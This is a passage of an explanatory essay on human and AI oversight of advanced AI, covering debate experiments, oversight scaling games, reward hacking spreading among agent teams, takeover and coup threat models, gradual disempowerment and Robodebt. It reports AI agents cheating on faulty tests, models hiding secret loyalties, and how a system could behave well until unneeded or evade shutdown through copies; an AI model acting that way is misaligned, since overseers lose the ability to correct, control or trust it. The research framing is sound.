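Chess is the best-known example of people adding something to a machine that could already beat them. In "freestyle" tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, players could use any computer help they liked. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that teams of people and programs, nicknamed centaurs, outperformed both the best people and the best machines. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a later analysis with less clear-cut results, compared the moves of teams and unaided programs with the choices of a stronger program from 2013. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places for matching that program's moves, but did slightly worse than the unaided programs on two measures of how serious their errors were.

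In centaur chess, the human often had to decide which program to follow when several disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) explains that this strategy stopped making sense once the programs became strong enough. Choosing between programs has since become worthwhile again because some work on different principles, but another program now does the choosing.

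People still enter correspondence chess tournaments, in which they may use computers and think about a move for days. The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) describes a world championship that lasted more than two years. The winner drew 14 games and won two. One of the two losing opponents apparently blundered by entering the wrong move, and the other seems to have forfeited nearly every game. Of the other 120 games, only one was won in the ordinary way.

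*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, concludes that people have fewer and fewer chances to improve a superior program's choice but can still make it worse. In the formula, e has fallen almost to zero but w has not. Chess therefore shows that people can improve a superhuman machine's choices for some years, and how that period can end.

### Work that is easier to check than to do

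Chess players have no quick way to verify that a move is best, but in some other tasks a weaker party can easily check a stronger one's work. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. A child who can multiply could therefore check a mathematician's answer.

Machine-checked proofs, such as that of the four color theorem, apply this idea on a large scale. For errors of logic, a proof checker has a c close to 100 percent and a w close to zero in the formula.

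*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes something similar for ordinary programming. People would review the decisions and contracts that AI's changes to a program must respect, such as a rule that no customer's data may leave a certain country. Machines, instead of people, would check each change against them. These rules are short, stable, and far fewer than the changes.

The proposal works only as well as the rules. A machine can confirm that a program keeps data in the country, but people have to think of that rule first. Sahai made the same point about the fusion plant, where a safety proof covers only what its model includes. And in many jobs, including a benefits referee's, no rule settles whether the work is good.

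### Debate between AI systems

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker supervisors judge the work of stronger AI systems. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an encouraging early experiment in which people who questioned an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on difficult tasks than either the assistant or the people alone. But that assistant was weak by today's standards, and the people could often tell when to doubt it.

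In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a more ambitious method called debate. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. For example, one AI might draft a long ruling that refuses an unemployment claim on the grounds that the claimant missed a deadline. A second AI replies that a postmark on page 40 of the file shows the claim was on time. The referee can then check page 40 instead of reading the whole file. The method relies on errors being easier to point out than to hide.

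*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people. Judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The experimenters arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Judges who heard from only one AI, which argued for one of the answers, did not improve.

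The improvement is real, but the judges were still wrong more than 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Groups of judges did better, reaching 65.3 percent accuracy with weighted voting. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that fall could be due to chance.

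Whether debate helps seems to depend on how the judge uses it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired stronger AI systems with weaker AI judges on programming and logic problems that had known answers. One system proposed a solution, another criticised it, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings, mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the judge did far less checking once a critic had spoken and treated the criticism as testimony. A single criticism worked about as well as a longer exchange. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a hospital or benefits office could try having a second AI system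 look for faults in the first one's answer before a person decides.

Debate may be more useful for training AI than for checking its finished work. During training, systems can learn reward hacking, or earning good scores by exploiting flaws in the grading. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training with debate reduced this, with the benefit emerging as training went on. The method could therefore give people better-behaved systems to supervise, but because an AI did the grading, the result doesn't show that people could judge those systems for themselves.

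### How oversight fails as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how much harder oversight becomes as the overseer falls behind. They had AI models play games in which one side tries to get past the other's supervision, and measured skill with Elo ratings, a system from chess. If the weaker side's rating in a game is d points lower, then

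chance that the weaker side wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

This gives 24 percent for a gap of 200 points, 9 percent for 400 and 1 percent for 800. A gap in general ability can produce a larger or smaller gap in a particular game, so Engels and colleagues measured that relationship for each game. They then estimated the overseer's chance of success against a system 400 points ahead in general ability:

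| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group through discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge who picked a side at random would succeed half the time. The estimates already assume the best available chain of overseers, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every check in the chain has to succeed, and four checks that each succeed 90 percent of the time would all succeed only 66 percent of the time (0.9^4). Engels and colleagues found that success generally falls further as the gap grows.

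These figures are rough because the games are simplified, the models acted deceptively only because they were told to, and the estimates extend trends among models from 2025 or earlier. The trends also differed between games. More capable models were better judges of debates but no better at misleading the judge, whereas in Backdoor Code extra ability helped attackers more than checkers. Human overseers have a further disadvantage that the games leave out, because they cannot improve with each new model as AI overseers can.

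AI companies do not appear to use scalable oversight methods such as debate in production yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company doing so.

### Can teams of AI check themselves?

If people cannot keep up, other AI systems might do the checking. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five AI supervisors that could interrupt an agent while it worked. The best two produced net gains of 29.1 and 27.5 points, and one of them was a small model that anyone can download. But like human reviewers, the supervisors raised false alarms. They did so in 8 percent of cases in which a weaker agent was succeeding, and in 18 percent of cases in which the strongest was. If every false alarm had ruined a task, even a supervisor that caught all the strongest agent's errors would have done more harm than good unless that agent failed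 more than about 15 percent of the time. The top supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also the model that cheated most in Gray Swan's tests, so a model that is good at catching other agents' failures may still behave badly itself.

Catching bad work may also not be enough to stop it from spreading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave 20,111 AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Agents could submit correct code that failed this test or report the fault, but some cheated by writing code that passed it, which the instructions forbade. In one experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94 percent of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

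Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet of the 172 agents that saw such a cheat in the team's shared record, nearly always labeled as rejected, 59 went on to cheat. They could still see in the record a method that passed the test. A reviewer's c can therefore be close to 100 percent for one agent's work while the same cheat keeps reappearing in the work of others. Hiding rejected work from the rest of the team might help, though Vaid did not report testing that.

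Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning that named the faulty test and the rule cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates in ordinary work could be quite different.

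Agents can also neglect safety without breaking any rule. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of nine agents built the program than when one agent did. On another task, a news recommender, the same model showed the smallest gap of all, at 3 points. Tests of a single agent are therefore a poor way to predict how a team of its copies will behave.

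Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and when they found that it was missing sick patients, they were less likely to fix it. Each agent was doing its assigned part. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the whole program, with the freedom to change any part of it.

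That remedy involved no human reviewer, so AI teams can take over a good deal of checking. But people chose the safety goal, noticed that the teams were missing it and changed how the teams were organised. A safety lead also doesn't help with a flaw that all copies of the model share. Diffusion of responsibility occurs in people too, and psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, so several human reviewers could reproduce the problem unless one of them is clearly in charge.

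### Why human reviewers miss errors

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, lowers the share of errors that people correct. This bias is hard to avoid when the machine is usually right. If an AI is right 99 times out of 100, its reviewer learns that approving is nearly always correct and gets little practice at recognising errors.

Telling people to check AI more actively isn't enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. They found far more defects in some tasks than in others, yet were equally confident across tasks. A manager could not have judged from their effort or confidence whether the checking had worked.

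When AI produces enough work, people can't review it all carefully, even if they try. If a company's AI agents made 10,000 changes to its software a day, reviewing each one for 15 minutes would take more than 300 people working eight-hour days. With 20 reviewers, the company could spend less than a minute on each change. Agents also produce plans, reasoning and messages to one another, often faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which a user stops paying attention to an agent's repeated requests for permission. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no research on how to extend human oversight to such large volumes of work.

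Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of speed in "Ironies of Automation", her 1983 article about industrial control rooms. Companies install a computer because it can decide faster or consider more factors than an operator can. The operator therefore cannot check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the overall result looks acceptable. She also cited evidence that even motivated people cannot keep watching for a rare event for much more than half an hour.

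A study of colonoscopies in Poland measured the loss of skill that Bainbridge had warned about. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may explain part of the fall. If the AI did cause the fall, it weakened experienced doctors' skills within a few months.

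Mitchell and colleagues describe a danger that did not exist in the control rooms Bainbridge wrote about. AI companies often train their systems on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next version will be harder to check. A system could also learn which failures people tend to overlook.

### Making human review more useful

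One remedy is to divide the work between the AI and the person. In most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis, each made the whole decision, and the person's was final. The 2026 analysis found better results when they handled different parts of a task. Nevada could let the tool find the relevant law and documents while the referee decides whether a witness is believable, without first seeing the tool's opinion. But that analysis does not establish that dividing the work caused the better results. The division also has to change whenever the AI becomes better at the person's part.

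Another remedy is to send people only the cases in which the AI is likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 rulings, and a warning system picks out 500 rulings that contain 60 of the errors. The reviewer from the start of this section, who corrects half of all errors and spoils 5 percent of correct outputs, would have these effects:

| Rulings reviewed | Errors corrected | Correct rulings spoiled | Net effect |
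|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 50 | 495 | 445 more errors |
| The 500 selected | 30 | 22 | 8 fewer errors |

The reviewer helps somewhat in the second case because 12 percent of the selected rulings are wrong, compared with 1 percent overall. That benefit depends on the warning system selecting rulings that are more likely to be wrong. The test on hospital records showed that medical AI systems differ in how well their stated confidence predicts their mistakes. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the AI's confidence on the deception questions was no better than chance at predicting whether it was right. A system that was deceiving its owners would also have no reason to flag its own work, so reviewers also need to check some cases chosen at random.

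Mitchell and colleagues collect further measures. Reviewers can write down their own decision before they see the AI's, which prevents them from drifting towards it. Employers can limit the length of shifts, avoid judging reviewers by how much they approve, and plant known errors among the AI's outputs to see how many the reviewers catch. If Nevada mixed old appeals with known answers into the referees' work, some with faulty drafts and some with correct ones, it could measure c and w and find out whether its reviews were improving the rulings. But such tests are a form of surveillance, and an employer could use the results to punish people.

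The remedy for lost skill is regular practice without AI. Practising on real cases can put people at risk, because a doctor who works unaided may miss a growth that the AI would have found. Airlines avoid this problem by training pilots in simulators, and referees could practise on old appeals. Although practice won't make people better than an AI that has overtaken them, it helps them take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Gaube and colleagues call this handover, the least demanding kind of effective oversight. An office whose staff can still do the work can also switch off a system it no longer trusts, even if decisions are then slower and less accurate for a while.

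## The outcomes that dependence on people is meant to prevent

A benefits agency can switch off an AI tool whenever it likes, because nothing about the tool prevents it. The power to switch AI off, or to refuse to work for its owners, matters far more in AI takeover, rule by a few and gradual disempowerment. In all three, people lose control because they can no longer withhold something that AI or its owners need.

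### AI takeover

A takeover would involve roughly these steps:

1. A very capable AI system has a goal that conflicts with what people want.
2. It can act by itself for long periods, and it has access to computers, money or machinery.
3. It gains more control because control helps it reach the goal.
4. People notice too late, or they try to stop it and fail.

An AI system could harm people without hating them. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain that a system might pursue extra resources and continued operation because they can help it complete a task, even if it doesn't value them for their own sake. They add that capable AI need not behave this way, and that each step requires its own evidence. For example, proving a famous conjecture does not show that an AI could escape its owners.

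AI's dependence on people can block the second and fourth steps. AI needs permissions, electricity and repairs, and people control all three. Permissions are the weakest barrier because software enforces them. An agent might find a flaw in the software or a stolen password, or an employee might give it wide access to save time. Electricity is a stronger barrier, since staff can cut the supply to a data centre in seconds if they know they should.

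Needing people for repairs is a slower check on AI. Meta reported in 2024 that while it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Software handled nearly all of them, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. But people still have to replace broken chips, which software can only work around. Faulty chips and memory caused 220 of the interruptions, equivalent to about 9 percent of the chips in a year. If that share broke permanently each year and nobody replaced them, 62 percent would still work after five years and 39 percent after ten. An AI system that nobody repaired would eventually fail, but it could do great harm first.

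Robots that could run power stations, replace chips and build chip factories would remove the protection that AI's dependence on people provides. Today's robots fail at most household tasks. But AI could operate without robots if people kept working for it. Power station workers do not ask what each customer does with the electricity. A system that controlled enough money could pay them, and one that controlled their managers' email accounts could give them instructions. AI's need for workers therefore prevents a takeover only if the workers find out what is happening and are able and willing to stop working.

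Sienicki and Sienicki also discuss why an off switch may not be enough. A system can run in many places, so shutting down one data centre leaves the copies elsewhere running. A dangerous system can also be hard to detect, because any system that needs people has a reason to behave well for as long as it needs them, whatever its goal. Its good behaviour during that time is weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

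People may also come to depend on the system too heavily to switch it off. In E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, music and conversation. They serve it with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence", each knowing one small part of it, until nobody understands the whole. When it begins to fail, they complain to a committee, which eventually admits that the equipment for repairing the Machine also needs repair. The people underground die when the Machine stops.

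Forster's Machine needs people to maintain it, as the safeguard argument requires, but they could not stop it by refusing to do so, because they would not survive without it. A hospital whose staff had forgotten how to work without an AI system would be in a similar but less severe position.

### Rule by a few

No ruler can arrest a million people or collect their taxes alone, so rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, chancellor of Germany. Many senior civil servants would not take his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and millions of workers went on strike. Kapp fled after four days. Refusal had also helped him at first, because army commanders would not fire on the rebels to defend the elected government.

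Refusal stops an order only if so many people refuse that the ruler can't replace them in time. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities removed and imprisoned him, and other officers led the troops in.

AI could provide the replacements. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe three ways in which AI more capable than people could help a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy:

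- A head of government or military commander replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader. The leader may have appointed them legally, but nobody in the chain of command would then refuse an illegal order.
- The head of an AI company builds systems with a secret loyalty. Military robots, for example, could pass every security test and carry out a coup after the army had deployed them.
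- A few officials or executives keep the best AI to themselves. They use its abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking to gain power until nobody can resist them.

A coup becomes easier well before AI can do every job. Plotters with $1 billion to buy the loyalty of 100,000 soldiers can offer each one $10,000. If autonomous weapons mean they need only 100 technicians instead, they can offer each one $10 million. They would also find it easier to check that 100 people are loyal and to keep the plan secret.

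An AI system could itself refuse to help with a coup. If a developer trained all copies of a model to reject illegal orders, the copies might be more dependable than soldiers, since threats to a family or a promise of promotion would not influence them. Such a model could still let authorised people correct it or shut it down. But plotters with enough control could then retrain it or replace it with a more obedient model.

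For this reason, Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to audit their models for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse, and give several parties access to the most capable systems. They want governments to buy AI for critical uses from more than one independent supplier. These measures would restore some of the protection that a large staff provides, since plotters would again need cooperation from people who do not answer to them. The measures would work less well if all the suppliers feared the same government.

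Using AI to take power might also endanger the plotters. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a reader argues that such a coup would make it very easy for AI with its own goals to take power instead. The plotters would have to trust their AI and could not easily use people to control it. This might deter a cautious plotter, but everyone else would be in danger from both the plotters and the AI.

### A supplier that set conditions

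A company that supplies AI can also refuse, as Anthropic did in 2026. The US military and intelligence agencies were already using its model Claude for tasks such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, insisted that its AI suppliers permit "any lawful use." Anthropic's chief executive rejected this demand on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) named two uses that the company would not allow.

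One of these outcomes is mass surveillance of Americans. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Amodei warned that AI could automatically combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. States have so far needed many people to do this. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees for a population of 16 million, and even more informers. AI could make surveillance on that scale possible with fewer people who might object or leak what they know.

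The other use was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human in the loop. Amodei objected first that current AI is not reliable enough, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. This objection will weaken as AI improves. He also objected that without proper oversight these weapons cannot be relied on to show the critical judgement that trained troops do. This second objection applies even to a weapon that follows orders perfectly, because part of a soldier's judgement is knowing when to refuse.

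According to the German broadcaster DW, a Pentagon spokesman said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed more about whether a supplier may set limits than about what the military should do.

Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its limits. He called these threats contradictory, because the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that Claude was essential. The second threat is a problem for the safeguard argument, because a government that needs someone's cooperation may compel it rather than bargain for it, as it does when it conscripts soldiers.

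The administration carried out the first threat. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the administration's measures of February 27 and March 3. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

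Hegseth had used two laws, so two courts heard the dispute. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. She permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures at issue in her court and called its case an "empty invocation of national security."

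On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and cited the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

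The judges disagreed about whether a company needs bad intentions to be a supply chain risk. The law covers anyone who might sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its operation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that opposes the ruling, explains that the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it. On that reading, the company's motive doesn't matter. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the law for "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that the majority's reading covers any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

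Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

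Anthropic has kept its conditions so far, but it has not prevented either use. The Pentagon can buy AI from companies that accept its terms, and Amodei had offered to help it move to another supplier. One company's refusal is therefore much like General Xu's. It would block a use only if every other capable supplier also refused.

It is also debatable whether suppliers should have such a veto. Voters did not choose Anthropic's managers, and a country whose army depends on a company's permission has another kind of rule by a few. The majority's fear that a weapon could stop working in battle is reasonable, even if one dislikes the Pentagon's conduct. Laws against the two uses would be a better safeguard than a contract, because they would bind every supplier and the Pentagon itself. Amodei himself says the law has not caught up with AI's ability to analyse people's data.

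### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without a rebellious machine or a plot. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions treat people fairly well partly because they need things from them, and that this incentive weakens as AI supplies the same things:

| | What people now supply | What this dependence gives them | What changes if AI supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and most of the spending | Wages, and firms that make what people want | Less income reaches workers, and firms pay less attention to what they want |
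| Culture | The minds that create ideas and pass them on | A limit on harmful ideas, which tend to die out with the groups they ruin | Harmful ideas can spread through machines |
| State | Taxes, soldiers, officials and everyday obedience | Schools, services and a say in government | The state has less reason to provide them |

For more than a century, about 60 percent of GDP in the United States has gone to pay for labour. Firms that hand decisions to AI may grow faster than those that keep people in charge, partly because minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions apply to human workers but not to AI. People may stop learning a job, and firms may stop teaching it, years before AI can do it well, which would leave fewer people able to compete with AI once it can. Wages could rise for a while, as the bottleneck argument implies, and then collapse before AI takes over the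 last tasks.

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may live better than today but have little influence over what the economy produces. In what they call absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Many goods could still be cheap, including endless entertainment.

The cultural step is harder to picture. A belief that destroys its followers normally spreads less well than one that helps them, because it needs living people to repeat it, but AI can repeat it too. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an emotional and sometimes threatening personality called Sydney. People posted their conversations with it, and the posts became training data for later models, some of which can easily slip into the same character. Sydney did little harm, but it is an early example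 of a pattern that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily. Friendships with AI could have a larger effect, since an always patient companion may come to influence what someone believes.

In politics, the change would begin with taxes. A state that lives on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive, usually by educating them, but it would no longer have to if it could live on taxes from AI companies instead. Police and soldiers can refuse to attack crowds of their own neighbours, whereas automated forces might obey. AI that predicts unrest could also help a government stop protests before they start. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain what the laws meant.

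Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another only shifts the burden. If the state taxed AI and paid everyone an income, for example, people would come to depend on the state just as it stopped depending on them, so it would matter even more that the state kept serving their interests. They concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, but they propose measuring it, for instance by tracking AI's share of GDP and how many major corporate decisions AI makes.

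The argument assumes that AI development continues smoothly while people lose their incomes and influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption in several gradual scenarios. The assumption is open to doubt because AI companies need investors and customers, and their data centres need planning permission and a stable electricity supply. Mass unemployment could cause a recession or a political revolt that interrupts AI development while people still have the power to stop it. But a slow enough decline in people's influence might never cause a crisis.

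### The intelligence curse

Countries that depend on oil revenue provide some evidence about states that do not need their citizens' work. Economists call it a resource curse when a country rich in oil or minerals does worse for its ordinary people than a country without them. One explanation is that rulers who can fund themselves by selling oil do not need a productive population and have to satisfy only the few people who run the industry and the army.

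The essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, published in 2025 by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, applies this explanation to AI. In its scenario, companies first stop hiring junior staff, then lay off people at higher and higher levels. Income comes more from owning AI and less from employing people. The powerful then lose their reason to invest in everyone else, much as the rulers of an oil state can neglect schools. AI would remove the need for people more thoroughly than oil does, because an oil state still needs doctors, clerks and soldiers.

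The evidence on whether oil wealth hinders democracy is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, some from as early as 1800, and found no general tendency for resource income to make them more authoritarian. Countries that depend on oil may differ from others in ways that already made democracy less likely.

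Norway was an established democracy before it found oil in 1969. It saved much of its oil revenue in a public fund that is now worth more than $300,000 for each resident, and it still educates its people well. So a state can have a large income that does not depend on its citizens' work and still serve them. But Norway set the fund's rules while its government needed its citizens as workers and taxpayers, as it still does. If the comparison with oil holds, societies should decide who will share the income from AI before people lose their bargaining power.

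### Votes, property and AI on people's side

Some writers think that people would keep enough power even if nobody needed their work. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that people could still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Voters could ban AI from critical sectors, let AI-run companies grow only as they earned trust, or require developers to vary how they train AI systems so that the systems did not all share the same goals.

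Pensioners are evidence for this view. Most of them no longer work, yet rich democracies spend about 8 percent of GDP on public pensions, partly because older people vote in large numbers. But pensioners live among workers who hope to draw a pension themselves, and in countries where officials and soldiers would probably not help a government that ignored an election. Votes may therefore offer less protection if AI can replace the people who make governments respect elections.

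*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) raises a different problem, which can arise even when everyone respects election results. Each time an institution bypasses people, they lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to challenge the next decision. Eventually they keep their votes and formal authority, but the real decisions happen elsewhere. A legislature that could no longer understand its budget without AI would be in this position, even if it passed the budget by a free vote.

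Owning property is another possible source of power. Landlords and shareholders receive income without working, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live on capital or public payments. But many people own almost nothing. The poorer half of American households receives roughly 13 percent of national income before tax but has only about 2.5 percent of household wealth. If wages disappeared and income followed wealth, the economy would have to grow more than fivefold for that half to receive as much as it does today. Even with that growth, it would have a much smaller share of the spending that determines what the economy produces.

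Broader ownership, such as through a public fund like Norway's, would help with this, but owners would still depend on courts and police to protect their property. The Russian nobility owned land for centuries without farming it, and lost it in 1917 when the state stopped defending their claims. People who own shares in AI companies but cannot influence whoever controls the police would be similarly vulnerable.

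Aligned AI might also help people defend themselves. An AI adviser could read every proposed law, explain to someone how it would affect them, and help them organise with others who share their interests. Large companies pay lobbyists to do this today, but ordinary citizens rarely have time for it. AI advisers might even solve the problem of competition by helping rivals negotiate an agreement they all prefer to a race.

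Kulveit and colleagues doubt that aligning individual systems would be enough. Each system could do what its user asked while competition still pushed people out of economic and political life. A citizen's AI adviser would also face the AI of companies and governments that can afford far more computing power. Good advice cannot replace bargaining power, since a union whose members have no work to withhold gains little from an excellent negotiator. AI advice would be most valuable while people still had votes and jobs to use, for example to win a share in AI companies before wages fell.

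### Lock-in

People have often recovered from bad rule, so it matters whether they could recover from these outcomes. Suppose a dictatorship has the same chance h of ending in each year. Then

chance that it lasts t years = (1 − h)^t

Lock-in means that h, the yearly chance that such a regime ends, has fallen close to zero. If h is 5 percent, half of these regimes end within about 14 years, and only 8 percent last for 50. If h is 0.1 percent, it takes almost 700 years for half of them to end, and 95 percent last for 50.

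Dictatorships have ended because rulers died, soldiers changed sides, the economy failed or another country intervened. After Stalin's death in 1953, his successors released more than a million prisoners within months. AI could remove some of these causes. Automated forces do not change sides unless someone hacks or reprograms them, and AI officials could keep enforcing a ruler's instructions after the ruler's death. Foreign intervention would still be possible unless the regime became too strong for its rivals or ruled the whole world.

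An AI takeover could last even longer. An AI system does not age and can keep copies of itself in many places. Once it could maintain its own hardware, people would have little chance of overpowering it. It would also have a reason to prevent anyone from building a rival. If it still needed people for repairs, they might be able to end its rule by refusing to work.

To reverse gradual disempowerment, people would have to rebuild their ability to run things, because there would be no ruler to overthrow. A state that replaced its benefits referees with AI this year could rehire them next year, but after forty years it would have no experienced referees and perhaps no law that a person could apply unaided. Companies that profited from the arrangement would oppose changing it, as would people who relied on it for income. *The Intelligence Curse* warns of a future in which today's power structures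 become "permanent and frozen."

Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and any realistic way to regain it. This could happen even if people survived in comfort. Some AI developers would accept that outcome if a benevolent AI were in charge, but Teslo thinks it looks much closer to a dystopia. Delegating a great deal to AI does not by itself make disempowerment permanent, because people can still go back if they keep the right to decide, have something to replace the AI with, and maintain institutions that can change the arrangement.

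## Harms that occur with people still in the loop

Automated injustice, unlike an AI takeover, does not require AI that can manage without people. Governments have already used software far simpler than today's AI to wrongly demand money from hundreds of thousands of people, while officials, lawyers and judges were in a position to object. These cases test the third step of the safeguard argument, that the people a system needs can notice bad uses of it and refuse to go along with them.

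### Robodebt

Australia bases many welfare payments on what a person earns each fortnight. Between July 2015 and November 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government compared the income people had reported with yearly figures from the tax office. If someone did not explain a difference, the system assumed they had earned the yearly figure in equal fortnightly amounts over the period, often the whole year.

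Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other six. The system would calculate

A$26,000 / 26 fortnights = A$1,000 per fortnight

It would then treat her as having hidden A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing, and demand that she repay benefits she had been entitled to.

Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The judge referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts. In June 2026 he approved a settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of A$112 million from 2021.

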